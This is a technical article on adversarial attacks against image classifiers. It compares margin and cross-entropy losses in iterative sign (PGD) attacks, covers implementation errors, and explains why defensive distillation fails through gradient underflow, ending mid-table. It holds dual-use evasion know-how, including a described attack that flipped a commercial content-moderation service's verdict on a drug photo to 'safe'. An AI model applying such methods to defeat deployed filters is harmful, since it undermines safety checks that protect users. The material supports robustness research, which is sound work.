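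For a linear classifier, the same division gives the smallest L∞ change needed for each class, as long as the valid range doesn't interfere. Fox and wolf each need 0.799 divided by 1.5, or 0.532, so 0.255 is the true minimum. Here the runner-up also needs the smallest change, but that isn't always so.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

A smaller step overshoots less but needs more steps. With a step size of 0.01, the example succeeds after 26 steps with a change of 0.26 instead of 0.3. The step size multiplied by the number of steps also has to exceed the budget, or the attack cannot use all of it. The early experiments chose settings that satisfy this condition:

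| Experiment | Budget | Step size | Steps | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | original image |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | original image |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | original image |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 or 100 | random |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 or 20 | random |

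Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε on the 0-to-255 scale. They considered this rule of thumb just enough to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. The ten steps Bhagoji and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 agree with the rule.

A random start needs more steps because a pixel that begins at one edge of the budget may have to move 2ε to reach the other. In the MNIST experiments, 2ε is 0.6, but 40 steps of 0.01 cover only 0.4.

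If the attack starts from the image itself and both the step size and the budget are multiples of 1/255, every altered image uses only the 256 pixel values that an image file can store. Saving the result then cannot undo the attack through rounding, which sometimes happened in Carlini and Wagner's experiments. A random start loses this small advantage unless the random amounts are also multiples of 1/255.

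Random starts let the attacker try again after a failure. Mądry and colleagues ran the loop with cross-entropy from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly concentrated, although the resulting images were far apart. This suggests that one start is nearly as good as another, but a small difference in the final loss can decide whether an image close to the boundary is misclassified. When they attacked an MNIST network that they had trained to resist such attacks, its accuracy was 93.2% with 40 steps and one start, and 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 starts. With 100 steps, it was 91.8% with one start and 89.3% with 20. These runs used cross-entropy, and restarts might help more or less with the margin loss.

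A random start is a poor choice for measuring L2 distortion in a single run. Random noise between −0.3 and 0.3 on each of 784 pixels has an L2 norm of about 4.8 before the attack takes a step. On digit images, where most pixels are fully black or white, clipping to the valid range removes the noise from about half of the pixels and leaves a norm of about 3.4. Bhagoji and colleagues, who report average L2 distances, started from the original image.

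Carlini and colleagues recommend trying several step sizes and checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the success rate. They add that running both BIM and PGD is of little use because the two are so similar.

### Searching for the smallest budget

Carlini and Wagner turned the iterative method into a minimum-distortion attack by fixing the step size at 1/256, trying different budgets, and keeping the smallest one that worked. Cinà and colleagues later used a binary search for the same purpose.

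The attack needs enough steps to reach the largest budget in the search. Ten steps of 1/256 move a pixel by at most 0.039, so raising the budget beyond that has no effect, and the image will wrongly appear to resist larger changes. The attacker can increase the number of steps with the budget or make the step size a fixed fraction of the budget.

Binary search also assumes that an attack that works at one budget works at every larger one. An adversarial example within 0.02 of the original is also within 0.03, so one still exists at the larger budget, but the attack may not find it. A larger budget changes where the projection takes effect, or where a random start falls, and the new path can miss an example that the old one found. The program should therefore save the best successful image from the whole search.

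For pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is the sensible upper limit because, as Bhagoji and colleagues point out, it lets an attacker turn any image solid grey. They stopped at 0.4 for MNIST.

### What a run costs

Each iteration needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Step 8 needs no extra forward pass, because the next iteration uses the same logits. The choice of loss hardly affects the amount of computation, since finding the largest of a few logits takes far less than running the network. An attack with 40 iterations therefore takes about 40 times as much computation as the fast gradient sign method, which needs a single backward pass. With 20 restarts, the attack takes 800 passes in each direction, and searching over ten budgets raises this to 8,000, unless the program stops early on images that already fool the network.

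This still takes much less computation than Carlini and Wagner's procedure. When they compared losses, they ran 10,000 steps of Adam for each of 20 values of c. Their L∞ attack was about ten times slower than iterative gradient sign, although no attack they tested took more than a few minutes per image.

White-box attacks take less computation than black-box attacks mainly because they can use backpropagation to get the gradient. Bhagoji and colleagues also ran the loop without access to the weights, estimating the gradient by making each pixel slightly brighter and then slightly darker and recording the network's output probabilities each time. For 784 pixels and 40 steps, this took 62,720 queries per image, compared with 40 backward passes for a white-box attack.

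### Early uses of the combination

Mądry and colleagues combined the loss with the sign method in June 2017. To test whether networks trained against PGD with cross-entropy would also resist other attacks, they used PGD to minimise Carlini and Wagner's loss, with 40 steps on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10. Their tables call this attack "CW". A second version, "CW+", sets κ to 50, a lead so large that the loss probably never reached its floor.

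In December 2017, Bhagoji and colleagues compared the margin loss with cross-entropy in the same loop, using the same budgets, step sizes and numbers of steps. They called the two versions IFGS-logit and IFGS-xent. They were mainly interested in black-box attacks and used the white-box runs as a baseline.

Some papers use the name "CW" for an attack that differs from Carlini and Wagner's original. For example, *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) reports results for a "C&W∞" attack. Following two earlier papers, it implements this attack by replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss inside PGD. The attack has a fixed perturbation budget, whereas Carlini and Wagner's own L∞ attack looks for the smallest change by shrinking a threshold, so results for one don't apply to the other.

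### Common errors

An attacker has to minimise Carlini and Wagner's loss, but most papers write the PGD update to maximise a loss, so combining them requires flipping a sign. Bhagoji and colleagues print an untargeted update that adds the sign of the loss gradient, along with a margin loss that the attacker has to lower. Used together as printed, these formulas make the network more confident in the correct class. Their program must have had the sign right, since the attack succeeded on nearly every image, and their single-step formula is correct. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* has a similar mismatch, with an update that adds the gradient and a targeted loss that the attacker has to lower. In the four-class example, the mistake is obvious after one step, because cat's lead over dog rises from 0.511 to 0.711 instead of falling.

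The correct loss to maximise is min(Z_r − Z_y, κ). A programmer who tries to correct the sign by swapping the two logits inside the maximum gets max(Z_r − Z_y, −κ) instead. With κ at zero, this faulty loss is zero for every correctly classified image, so its gradient is zero and the attack never moves. A large κ can hide the mistake. With κ at 50, the faulty loss works on any image where the true class's logit leads by less than 50, but it has no cap to stop the attack once the label has changed.

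**Probabilities in place of logits.** Many networks end with a softmax, and a program that feeds their output into the margin loss minimises a difference of probabilities. This is candidate f2 from Carlini and Wagner's list. In their tests on MNIST with random targets and one of their three ways of handling the pixel range, f2 succeeded on 44% of the images, compared with 100% for the logit version, f6. The gap should be smaller for a sign attack, at least until the gradients round to zero, which happens in 32-bit arithmetic by the time the true class leads every other class by about 104 logits. On the four-class example, the faulty version takes the same three steps as the correct one, so a test this small would not reveal the error.

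If the network provides only probabilities, the attacker can take their logarithms. As Bhagoji and colleagues explain, this recovers each logit up to a constant shared by all classes, which cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. Logarithms cannot recover a probability that has been rounded to zero. They used this method on Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, which returned only confidence scores. With 192 queries and a budget of 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, they changed its verdict on a photograph of drugs from "drug", with a score of 0.99, to "safe", with a score of 0.96.

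If the program picks the runner-up class only once, the attack keeps targeting that class even after another becomes easier to reach. Suppose a two-pixel classifier gives cat a logit 0.200 above dog's and 0.205 above fox's. The gradient of the dog logit minus the cat logit is (0.1, 0.1), the gradient of the fox logit minus the cat logit is (1, −0.7), and the step size is 0.1. The first step targets dog and brightens both pixels, which reduces cat's leads over dog and fox to 0.180 and 0.175. If the program picks the runner-up again at every step, it now targets fox and succeeds after two more steps, with a largest pixel change of 0.3. If it keeps targeting dog, it needs seven steps and a pixel change of 0.7, and the classifier's new label is still fox.

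A related mistake is to use the second-highest logit as the runner-up. The two are the same only while the network classifies the input correctly. Once the label has changed, the second-highest logit may belong to the true class. The loss is then the true logit minus itself, which has zero gradient, so an attack with a positive κ stops too early.

The attack can go wrong if the step size, the budget and the pixels are on different scales. A step size of 2 is reasonable for pixels from 0 to 255 but is twice the full range for pixels from 0 to 1. Many programs also rescale the pixels before passing them to the network. If they divide by 0.25, a budget of 0.03 in the original pixels becomes 0.12 in the rescaled ones, and the limits of the valid range also change.

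When the attack uses several restarts, an image counts as fooled if any restart succeeds. Suppose two restarts each fool 60% of the images, but not the same ones, and together they fool 80%. The attack's success rate is 80%. A program that reports the better of the two averages would give 60%, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting image by image for the same reason when an evaluation combines several attacks.

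Carlini and colleagues' checklist includes tests that can expose several of these errors without any knowledge of the code. The iterative attack should do better than a single step, a larger budget should raise the success rate, and a very large budget should reduce the network's accuracy to that of random guessing.

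## Why the loss can give smaller distortion, and by how much

Carlini and Wagner preferred the margin loss because it gave the smallest L2 changes of the seven losses they compared. Their explanation relies on their attack minimising a weighted sum of a distance and a loss. A sign attack doesn't minimise such a sum, so any advantage the loss gives it must come from the direction of the steps or from how soon they stop.

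### The penalty-constant explanation

Carlini and Wagner minimise

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where δ is the change to the image and the constant c sets how much distance the solver will accept in return for a lower loss. If c is too small, every move costs more in distance than it gains in loss, and the image stays where it is. If c is too large, the solver takes whichever route lowers the loss fastest and ignores the distance. They found that the best choice was often the smallest c that still produced an adversarial example. This choice gave a distance within 5% of the best they could find with any c on 70% of images, and within 30% on 98%.

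One value of c can work for the whole path only if the loss falls at a fairly steady rate. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial example and found that the target's logit rises almost linearly (correlation above 0.9). The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the decision boundary.

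Suppose the adversarial example is at a distance of 2, only two classes matter, and the true class's lead over the target falls steadily from 14 to 0 along the way. The table shows how fast each loss falls per unit of distance.

| Loss the attacker minimises | Rate at the start | Rate at the boundary | Smallest c that moves the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | 7 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 − p_t (candidate f4) | 0.0000058 | 1.75 | 172,000 |
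| log p_y (untargeted cross-entropy, sign reversed) | 0.0000058 | 3.5 | 172,000 |
| −log p_t (targeted cross-entropy) | 7 | 3.5 | 0.14 |

With f4, the image doesn't move until c reaches about 172,000, and near the boundary the same c makes the loss outweigh the distance by a factor of 300,000. With the margin loss, a c just above 0.14 works from the original image to the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's measurements are consistent with this. The margin loss rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though with more distortion than necessary. f4 needed an average c of a million.

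They give the same explanation for cross-entropy, which they call f1 and whose gradient grew from about 2^−20 to 2^−1 along the way. The explanation fits only untargeted cross-entropy, whose rate in the table rises by a similar factor. The rate for targeted cross-entropy falls by half.

The explanation doesn't carry over to sign steps, which have no c and ignore the size of the gradient.

### Distortion in the seven-loss comparison

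Carlini and Wagner compared the losses on 1,000 random MNIST cases. The table gives the mean L2 distortion of successful attacks for four of the losses. These attacks used a change of variables that keeps every pixel in the valid range. Percentages show the success rate where it was below 100%.

| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, cross-entropy | 2.46 | 4.35 | 7.76 |
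| f4, probability | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5, logarithm of a probability | 1.97 | 3.58 | 6.42 |
| f6, margin loss | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

In this comparison, attacks using cross-entropy needed 25% to 29% more distortion than attacks using the margin loss. Across all three methods tested for handling the pixel range, they needed 18% to 34% more.

Cross-entropy did better in these results than the paper's text suggests, where Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of the seven losses and report a threefold difference between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy succeeded on every image. The three losses that use probabilities directly, f2, f3 and f4, all had larger distortions than cross-entropy for the easiest target, and they often failed. The threefold difference fits f4, which needed between 2.6 and 3.9 times the distortion of the margin loss for that target.

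The distortion with f5 was within 7% of that with the margin loss in every comparison, which also weakens the case against cross-entropy. The formula for f5 is misprinted, but both plausible corrections give a loss with a strong gradient at the start, and one of them is targeted cross-entropy plus a constant. So under the penalty method, a loss based on probabilities can do almost as well as the margin loss if its gradient doesn't vanish at the original image.

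### One boundary or an average of several

In a sign attack, the margin loss moves the input toward the boundary with one class, while untargeted cross-entropy moves it in a direction averaged over all the wrong classes. In the four-class example from the previous section, the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.40, dog 0.24, and fox and wolf 0.18 each. The attack with the margin loss brightened both pixels, which raised the dog logit, and needed a budget of 0.255.

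For cross-entropy, the weighted sum over the wrong classes is

0.24 × (1, 1) + 0.18 × (−1, 0.5) + 0.18 × (−1, −0.5) = (−0.12, 0.24).

Fox and wolf together outweigh dog on the first pixel, so the first step darkens that pixel and brightens the second. The later steps do the same.

| Step | Pixels | Lead over dog | Lead over fox | Lead over wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.511 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
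| 1 | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.511 | 0.649 | 0.749 |
| 3 | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.511 | 0.349 | 0.649 |
| 5 | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.511 | 0.049 | 0.549 |

Cat's lead over dog never changes, because dog loses as much from the first pixel as it gains from the second. Cat's lead over fox shrinks by 1.5 times the pixel change, so closing it takes a change of 0.799 divided by 1.5, or 0.532. This is more than twice the change needed with the margin loss. The pixels start at 0.50, so they can move by only 0.50 before reaching black or white. After five steps they have reached those limits, and cat is still ahead of fox by 0.049.

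A random start can correct the cross-entropy attack. If the start brightens both pixels by 0.15, dog's probability rises enough to outweigh fox and wolf on the first pixel, and the cross-entropy attack then also moves toward dog.

The average can also be the better guide. Suppose a classifier gives cat 0.45, dog 0.30 and fox 0.25, with relative gradients of (1, 1) for dog and (−2, 1.5) for fox. The margin loss picks dog, the runner-up, and brightens both pixels. Cat's lead over dog is log(0.45/0.30), or 0.405, and it shrinks by twice the pixel change, so the attack needs a change of 0.203. The cross-entropy gradient is

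0.30 × (1, 1) + 0.25 × (−2, 1.5) = (−0.20, 0.675),

so cross-entropy darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, toward fox. Cat's lead over fox is larger, at 0.588, but it shrinks by 3.5 times the pixel change. A change of 0.168 is enough.

The margin loss doesn't account for how quickly each lead shrinks. Cross-entropy partly does, because a class with a steep gradient contributes more to the sum, but it can also follow a compromise direction that works well for no class.

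An attacker with more computing time can avoid the problem by aiming at each wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. With ten classes, this takes nine attacks instead of one. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient and often less accurate version of this procedure. In the last example, a targeted attack aimed at fox with the margin loss also needs only 0.168.

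### Stopping at the boundary

When κ is zero, the margin loss reaches its floor at the decision boundary, so the attack stops changing the image there. Unless the program tests for success after each step, an attack using cross-entropy keeps changing the image until the steps run out, and many pixels end up at the edge of the perturbation budget.

Stopping once the label changes can reduce distortion more than a better direction does. Suppose an attack on the cat, dog and fox classifier has a step size of 0.01, a budget of 0.30, 40 steps and no test for success. With cross-entropy, the label changes after 17 steps, when each pixel has moved by 0.17, but the pixels keep moving until each has moved by 0.30. With the margin loss, the label changes after 21 steps and the pixels stop at 0.21. The margin loss therefore gives the less distorted image, even though cross-entropy found a closer boundary.

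*A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) also reports that iterative sign attacks tend to finish at or near the edge of the budget. It attributes this to the projection and proposes an attack without one, in which each step moves the image a fixed fraction of the way toward the corner of the budget given by the signs of the gradient. But projection only brings an image back when a step has taken it outside the budget. The image keeps moving outward because the loss still has a nonzero gradient after the attack has succeeded. The proposed attack would also approach the edge if the signs of the gradient stayed the same, and with a fraction of 0.1 the image would be 90% of the way there after 22 steps. However, each step also pulls the image toward the original, which can reduce distortion when the gradient changes direction.

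The floor has a larger effect in Carlini and Wagner's own attack, because once the loss reaches it, the distance term pulls the image back toward the original. According to *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019), this makes the lead oscillate around the required value, and the attack keeps the least distorted successful image. A sign attack has no term that pulls the image back, so any unnecessary distortion from the early steps remains in the final image.

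A positive κ makes the attack stop later. In the example, with a κ of 0.1, the attack using the margin loss would continue until dog led by 0.1, which takes 26 steps instead of 21.

### Sign attacks that differ only in the loss

Bhagoji and colleagues changed only the loss in their white-box comparison. The table shows their results, with cross-entropy first and the margin loss second in each cell. Models A to D classify MNIST digits, with a budget of 0.3. The other three networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with a budget of 8. Their budget and L2 distances are on the 0-to-255 scale.

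| Network | Untargeted, one step: success (%) | Untargeted, iterative: mean L2 | Targeted, one step: success (%) | Targeted, iterative: mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 69.2 / 90.1 | 4.4 / 2.1 | 30.1 / 30.1 | 4.7 / 2.7 |
| Model B | 84.7 / 98.8 | 4.75 / 1.6 | 29.6 / 29.4 | 4.6 / 2.4 |
| Model C | 67.9 / 76.5 | 4.7 / 2.2 | 33.2 / 33.0 | 4.6 / 3.0 |
| Model D | 98.3 / 100 | 5.6 / 1.2 | 61.5 / 60.9 | 4.7 / 2.0 |
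| Resnet-32 | 82.6 / 86.8 | 247.2 / 66.1 | 23.7 / 23.5 | 200.4 / 89.5 |
| Resnet-28-10 | 86.4 / 87.4 | 278.7 / 75.4 | 28.0 / 27.6 | 215.7 / 99.0 |
| Standard CNN | 93.9 / 98.5 | 314.3 / 80.3 | 43.8 / 40.2 | 262.4 / 127.8 |

The iterative attacks succeeded on at least 98% of images with either loss, except in the targeted attack on the standard CNN, where the margin loss succeeded on 95 of 100 images and cross-entropy on 99. Although the success rates were close, cross-entropy's mean L2 distance was 2.1 to 4.7 times that of the margin loss in untargeted attacks and 1.5 to 2.4 times in targeted ones.

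The one-step columns help to separate the effect of direction from the effect of stopping. A single step of size ε moves nearly every pixel by the same amount whichever loss the attacker uses, and there is no later step to skip, so only the direction can affect the success rate. In untargeted attacks, the margin loss gave a higher success rate on all seven networks, by 1 to 21 percentage points. In targeted attacks, it gave no improvement and was slightly worse on most networks. The targeted result fits the gradient formulas, since targeted cross-entropy and the margin loss have almost the same gradient on an image the network classifies confidently.

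Yet the margin loss also greatly reduced the distance in the iterative targeted attacks, where its first step had no advantage. The two losses may give different step directions later in the attack, but the main cause is probably that the margin attack stops earlier. On CIFAR-10, one step of size 1 on all 3,072 colour values gives an L2 distance of 55.4. The untargeted margin attack on Resnet-32 has a mean of 66.1, only slightly higher, so most of those attacks must have stopped, or at least stayed close to the boundary, after one or two of their ten steps. The cross-entropy attack went much further, with a mean of 247.2.

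The simplified loss that Bhagoji and colleagues print has no floor, but these short distances suggest that their program had one or something equivalent. Their result for a CIFAR-10 network trained on iterative attacks also supports this. A single margin-loss step had a mean distance of 346.6, which is 79.1% of cross-entropy's 438.2. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, by Bhagoji, He and colleagues, gives that network's accuracy on unaltered images as 79.1%. A loss with a floor would leave the other 20.9% of images unchanged because the network already misclassifies them. The single-step distances on the networks in the table don't show this pattern, so the program may have differed between experiments.

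If stopping is the main cause, the advantage in distance should disappear when attacks fail, because neither loss then has a reason to stop. The results on adversarially trained networks mostly agree:

| Network and training examples | Success (%) | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, one-step | 79.1 / 78.5 | 4.2 / 3.1 |
| Model A, one-step from several networks | 93.0 / 96.2 | 4.1 / 2.7 |
| Model A, iterative | 10.8 / 11.0 | 3.6 / 3.6 |
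| Resnet-32, one-step | 100 / 100 | 200.6 / 73.7 |
| Resnet-32, one-step from several networks | 100 / 100 | 201.3 / 85.3 |
| Resnet-32, iterative | 54.9 / 57.3 | 398.7 / 252.4 |

The mean distances cover all images, including those where the attack failed. On the MNIST network trained on iterative attacks, about 89% of attacks failed with either loss, and the mean distances were equal. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, the margin loss succeeded more often and still gave a smaller mean distance, though part of that difference comes from images it left unchanged.

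These experiments measure how far an attack moves an image within a fixed budget, not the smallest budget it needs. Zhang and colleagues evaluate fixed-budget attacks by their success rate at each budget, and use expected distortion for attacks that always succeed. The L2 figures above use expected distortion for a fixed-budget attack. Adding a test for success to the cross-entropy attack would remove much of its extra distance without changing the loss. To measure the effect of direction alone, an experimenter would have to use that test with both losses and search for the smallest successful budget for each image.

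### Attacks that also differ in the procedure

Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest budget, but they changed the optimiser as well as the loss. They compared their L∞ attack with iterative gradient sign, which they define using the ordinary training loss. The table gives mean L∞ distances.

| Dataset and target | Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
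| MNIST, random | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, least likely class | 0.01 | 0.03 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their attack needed 7% to 17% less distortion in five of the six comparisons and 18% more in the other, which used the easiest CIFAR-10 targets. They write that their attacks found closer adversarial examples for every distance measure on all three datasets, which is incorrect for those targets. In the same passage, they more accurately describe their L∞ results as comparable in quality to earlier work but with a higher success rate. One possible reason for the exception is that their search lowers its threshold by a tenth at a time, so it can stop at a change slightly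 larger than the smallest one that works.

The tie on ImageNet, at a change of 0.004, is uninformative because that is one brightness level out of 256, the smallest change an image file can store, and even the one-step attack achieved it. The differences for random and least likely targets are much larger, although rounding makes the exact ratios uncertain. The sign attack also failed on 1% and 2% of these images. The larger gap could come from the loss, since ImageNet has a thousand classes to average over, or from the optimiser. Averaging should make little difference at the start of a targeted attack on a confidently classified image, which suggests that the gap comes from the optimiser or the later steps.

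Another comparison uses the same margin loss with different procedures. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked their MNIST Model A using estimated gradients, without access to its weights. They compared their iterative sign attack with ZOO, an existing attack that also minimises the Carlini and Wagner loss but uses an Adam-like optimiser and changes the image coordinate by coordinate.

| Procedure | Untargeted mean L2 | Targeted mean L2 | Queries per image |
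|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative sign steps | 2.1 | 2.7 | 62,720 |
| ZOO | 1.5 | 2.1 | 770,000 |

Both attacks succeeded on at least 99.7% of images. The sign attack's distances match its white-box results on the same network, so estimating the gradient seems to have barely increased them. ZOO reduced the L2 distance by a further 22% to 29%, which is unsurprising because sign steps are inefficient under the L2 norm. For the untargeted attack on Model A, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss had already reduced the distance from 4.4 to 2.1.

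### Targeted attacks with equal-sized steps

Ozbulak and colleagues found a case in which cross-entropy needs less distortion. They attacked a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, creating 1,000 targeted adversarial examples with each of four methods, and counted the steps until the predicted label changed to the target. In one experiment, they multiplied every method's gradient by the same constant. In the other, they rescaled each step so that its absolute pixel changes added up to the same total.

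| Source of the step | Steps, same multiplier | Steps, same total change |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Target's logit only | 134 | 80 |
| Margin loss gradient | 126 | 95 |

The results of the first experiment mainly reflect the size of each gradient. Taking the sign turns tiny entries into full steps, so the sign method changes the image more at each step and looks fast. When the total change was held equal, the sign method was the slowest and ordinary cross-entropy was the fastest. Cross-entropy also had the smallest L2 distortion of the four. Individual step counts varied widely, with standard deviations of 28 for cross-entropy and 52 for the margin loss, but with 1,000 examples each, the difference between 55 and 95 steps is far too large to be chance.

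This result is evidence against any general claim that the margin loss gives smaller distortion. It is weaker evidence about combining the margin loss with sign steps, because Ozbulak and colleagues took the sign only of the cross-entropy gradient. Their measure of equal perturbation also puts sign steps at a disadvantage, since a sign step spreads its perturbation over every pixel while an ordinary gradient step concentrates it where it has the most effect. They report that the sign method, which is designed to limit L∞ distance, had much smaller L∞ distances than the other methods.

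The size of the difference is also hard to reconcile with their theorem, which implies that the two losses have nearly the same gradient while the network is still confident in another class. Differences could arise later, when cross-entropy averages over several classes, or they could come from the implementation. Ozbulak and colleagues set κ to 20 and gave the two logit gradients separate multipliers, which they adjusted to produce the required lead, whereas Carlini and Wagner's loss always weights the two gradients equally.

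### How close the attacks come to the true minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how much distortion a perfect attack would need, which comparisons between attacks can't show. Their network was small enough to analyse exactly, with three layers, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy on MNIST. They chose ten images and targeted all nine wrong classes for each, giving 90 cases. For each case they first ran the Carlini and Wagner attack, with the margin loss and κ at zero. They then ran Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists, and used binary search to find the smallest such distance to within 0.001.

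Reluplex finished on 38 of the 90 cases for the L∞ distance. On these, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. The average improvement per case was 11.6%. On an adversarially trained version of the network, Reluplex finished on 81 cases, with means of 0.211 and 0.193 and the same average improvement. The 38 cases may be unusually easy, since the attack's mean distance over all 90 was 0.063.

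On this network, changing the loss could not have reduced the attack's average distortion by much more than a tenth in the cases that finished. The experiment doesn't test cross-entropy or sign steps, so it can't show how much of the attack's accuracy comes from the margin loss.

The room for improvement also seems limited in larger networks. In Cinà and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark, the basic iterative method, which normally uses cross-entropy, came close to the leading attack when combined with a search over budgets. The true minimum distortion could still be lower than anything those attacks found.

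In many of the cases Carlini, Katz and their co-workers examined, the attack missed by much more than its average, and the true minimum was 30% or 40% below its result. Gradient descent had first moved away from the closest adversarial example and settled on one farther away. Starting with a small step toward the closest example led the attack to it, but an attacker doesn't know that direction in advance, and random starting steps didn't help significantly.

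## Why the loss works on defensively distilled networks

Defensive distillation trains a classifier in a way that makes the gradient of the usual loss so small that a computer rounds it to zero. A sign attack takes the same size step whether the gradient is one or one millionth, but it can't take a step when the gradient is exactly zero. The margin loss avoids this rounding because it uses the logits rather than the probabilities.

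### The defence

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) adapted distillation, a technique for shrinking networks in which a small network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and hoped the second would be harder to attack.

The procedure relies on the temperature T, a number that divides every logit before the softmax:

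p_i = exp(Z_i / T) / (sum over all classes j of exp(Z_j / T)).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 100 they give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These become the new "soft" labels. A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
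3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly uses derivatives to find the few pixels that most favour the target class and sets them to an extreme value. They attacked 100 test images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network. Each attempt could change up to 112 input values.

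| Temperature in training | MNIST success (%) | CIFAR-10 success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| 1 | 91 | 92.78 |
| 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

At a temperature of 100, the attack reached its target in about four of the 900 attempts on MNIST. The defence had little effect on accuracy on unaltered images. At a temperature of 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues wrote that even an attacker who knew about the defence had no clear way to adapt to it.

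### What the training does to the logits

Papernot and colleagues thought that distillation made the network smoother. They showed that if the logits stay the same, a higher temperature makes every output probability less sensitive to the pixels. The network runs at temperature 1 after training, so this result doesn't apply to it directly. Their intuition was that the weights keep the lower sensitivity, though they said the idea needed further formal analysis.

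But training at a high temperature makes the logits larger. As Carlini and Wagner explain, training pushes the probability of the correct class toward 1 whatever the softmax temperature. To give the same probabilities at a temperature of 100 as at 1, the logits have to be 100 times as large. The cat picture would need logits of 200, 100 and 0 to bring cat's probability back to 0.665. The logits stay this large when the temperature returns to 1, so dog's probability falls from 0.245 to about 4 × 10^−44.

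Carlini and Wagner measured this growth when they replicated the defence on MNIST. The L1 norm of the logits, which is the sum of their absolute values, averaged 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482, or 83 times as much, on the network distilled at a temperature of 100. The standard deviation on the distilled network was 457, so some images must have had much smaller logits than others.

The original measurements show the same effect on confidence. Papernot and colleagues report an average confidence of 81.06% for the CIFAR-10 network distilled at a temperature of 20, counting every mistake as zero. The network classified 81.39% of the images correctly, so its average confidence on those images must have been about 99.6%.

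Most of the defence seems to come from the large logits, and little of it from the soft labels. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, trained a single network at a high temperature, without a teacher, and ran it at a temperature of 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, it matched the fully distilled network in accuracy and resistance to attack.

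Papernot and colleagues had attributed the defense's effect to the soft labels, because these carry information about which classes resemble each other. As evidence, they trained a network on cruder labels, with a fixed 0.9 for the correct class, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They don't mention raising the temperature for that network. If it trained at the usual temperature of 1, nothing would have made its logits grow, and the result is consistent with Katzir and Elovici's.

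### The gradient in 32-bit arithmetic

Suppose an ordinary network gives a cat picture logits of 5 for cat, 0 for dog and −1 for fox, and distillation at a temperature of 100 multiplies each by exactly 100. The new logits are 500, 0 and −100.

A program cannot calculate exp(500) in 32-bit arithmetic, whose largest number is about 3.4 × 10^38. It therefore first subtracts the largest logit from every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Cat's exponential becomes exp(0), which is 1, and dog's becomes exp(−500), about 7 × 10^−218. The smallest positive 32-bit number is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so dog's exponential underflows, meaning the program stores it as zero, and so does fox's. The stored probabilities are exactly 1 for cat and 0 for dog and fox.

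The gradient of untargeted cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability. All these weights are now zero, so the gradient is zero at every pixel and the image doesn't change. Every later step gives the same result, so extra steps and a larger budget don't help. A random start moves the image, but the attack then stays at the new point unless the noise happens to bring the image close to the boundary.

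The table compares the losses on both networks. Each cell lists the weights on the gradients of the cat, dog and fox logits, in the direction the attacker moves. Dog is the target in the targeted attacks and the runner-up in the untargeted ones.

| Loss | Logits 5, 0, −1 | Logits 500, 0, −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | −0.0091, 0.0067, 0.0025 | 0, 0, 0 |
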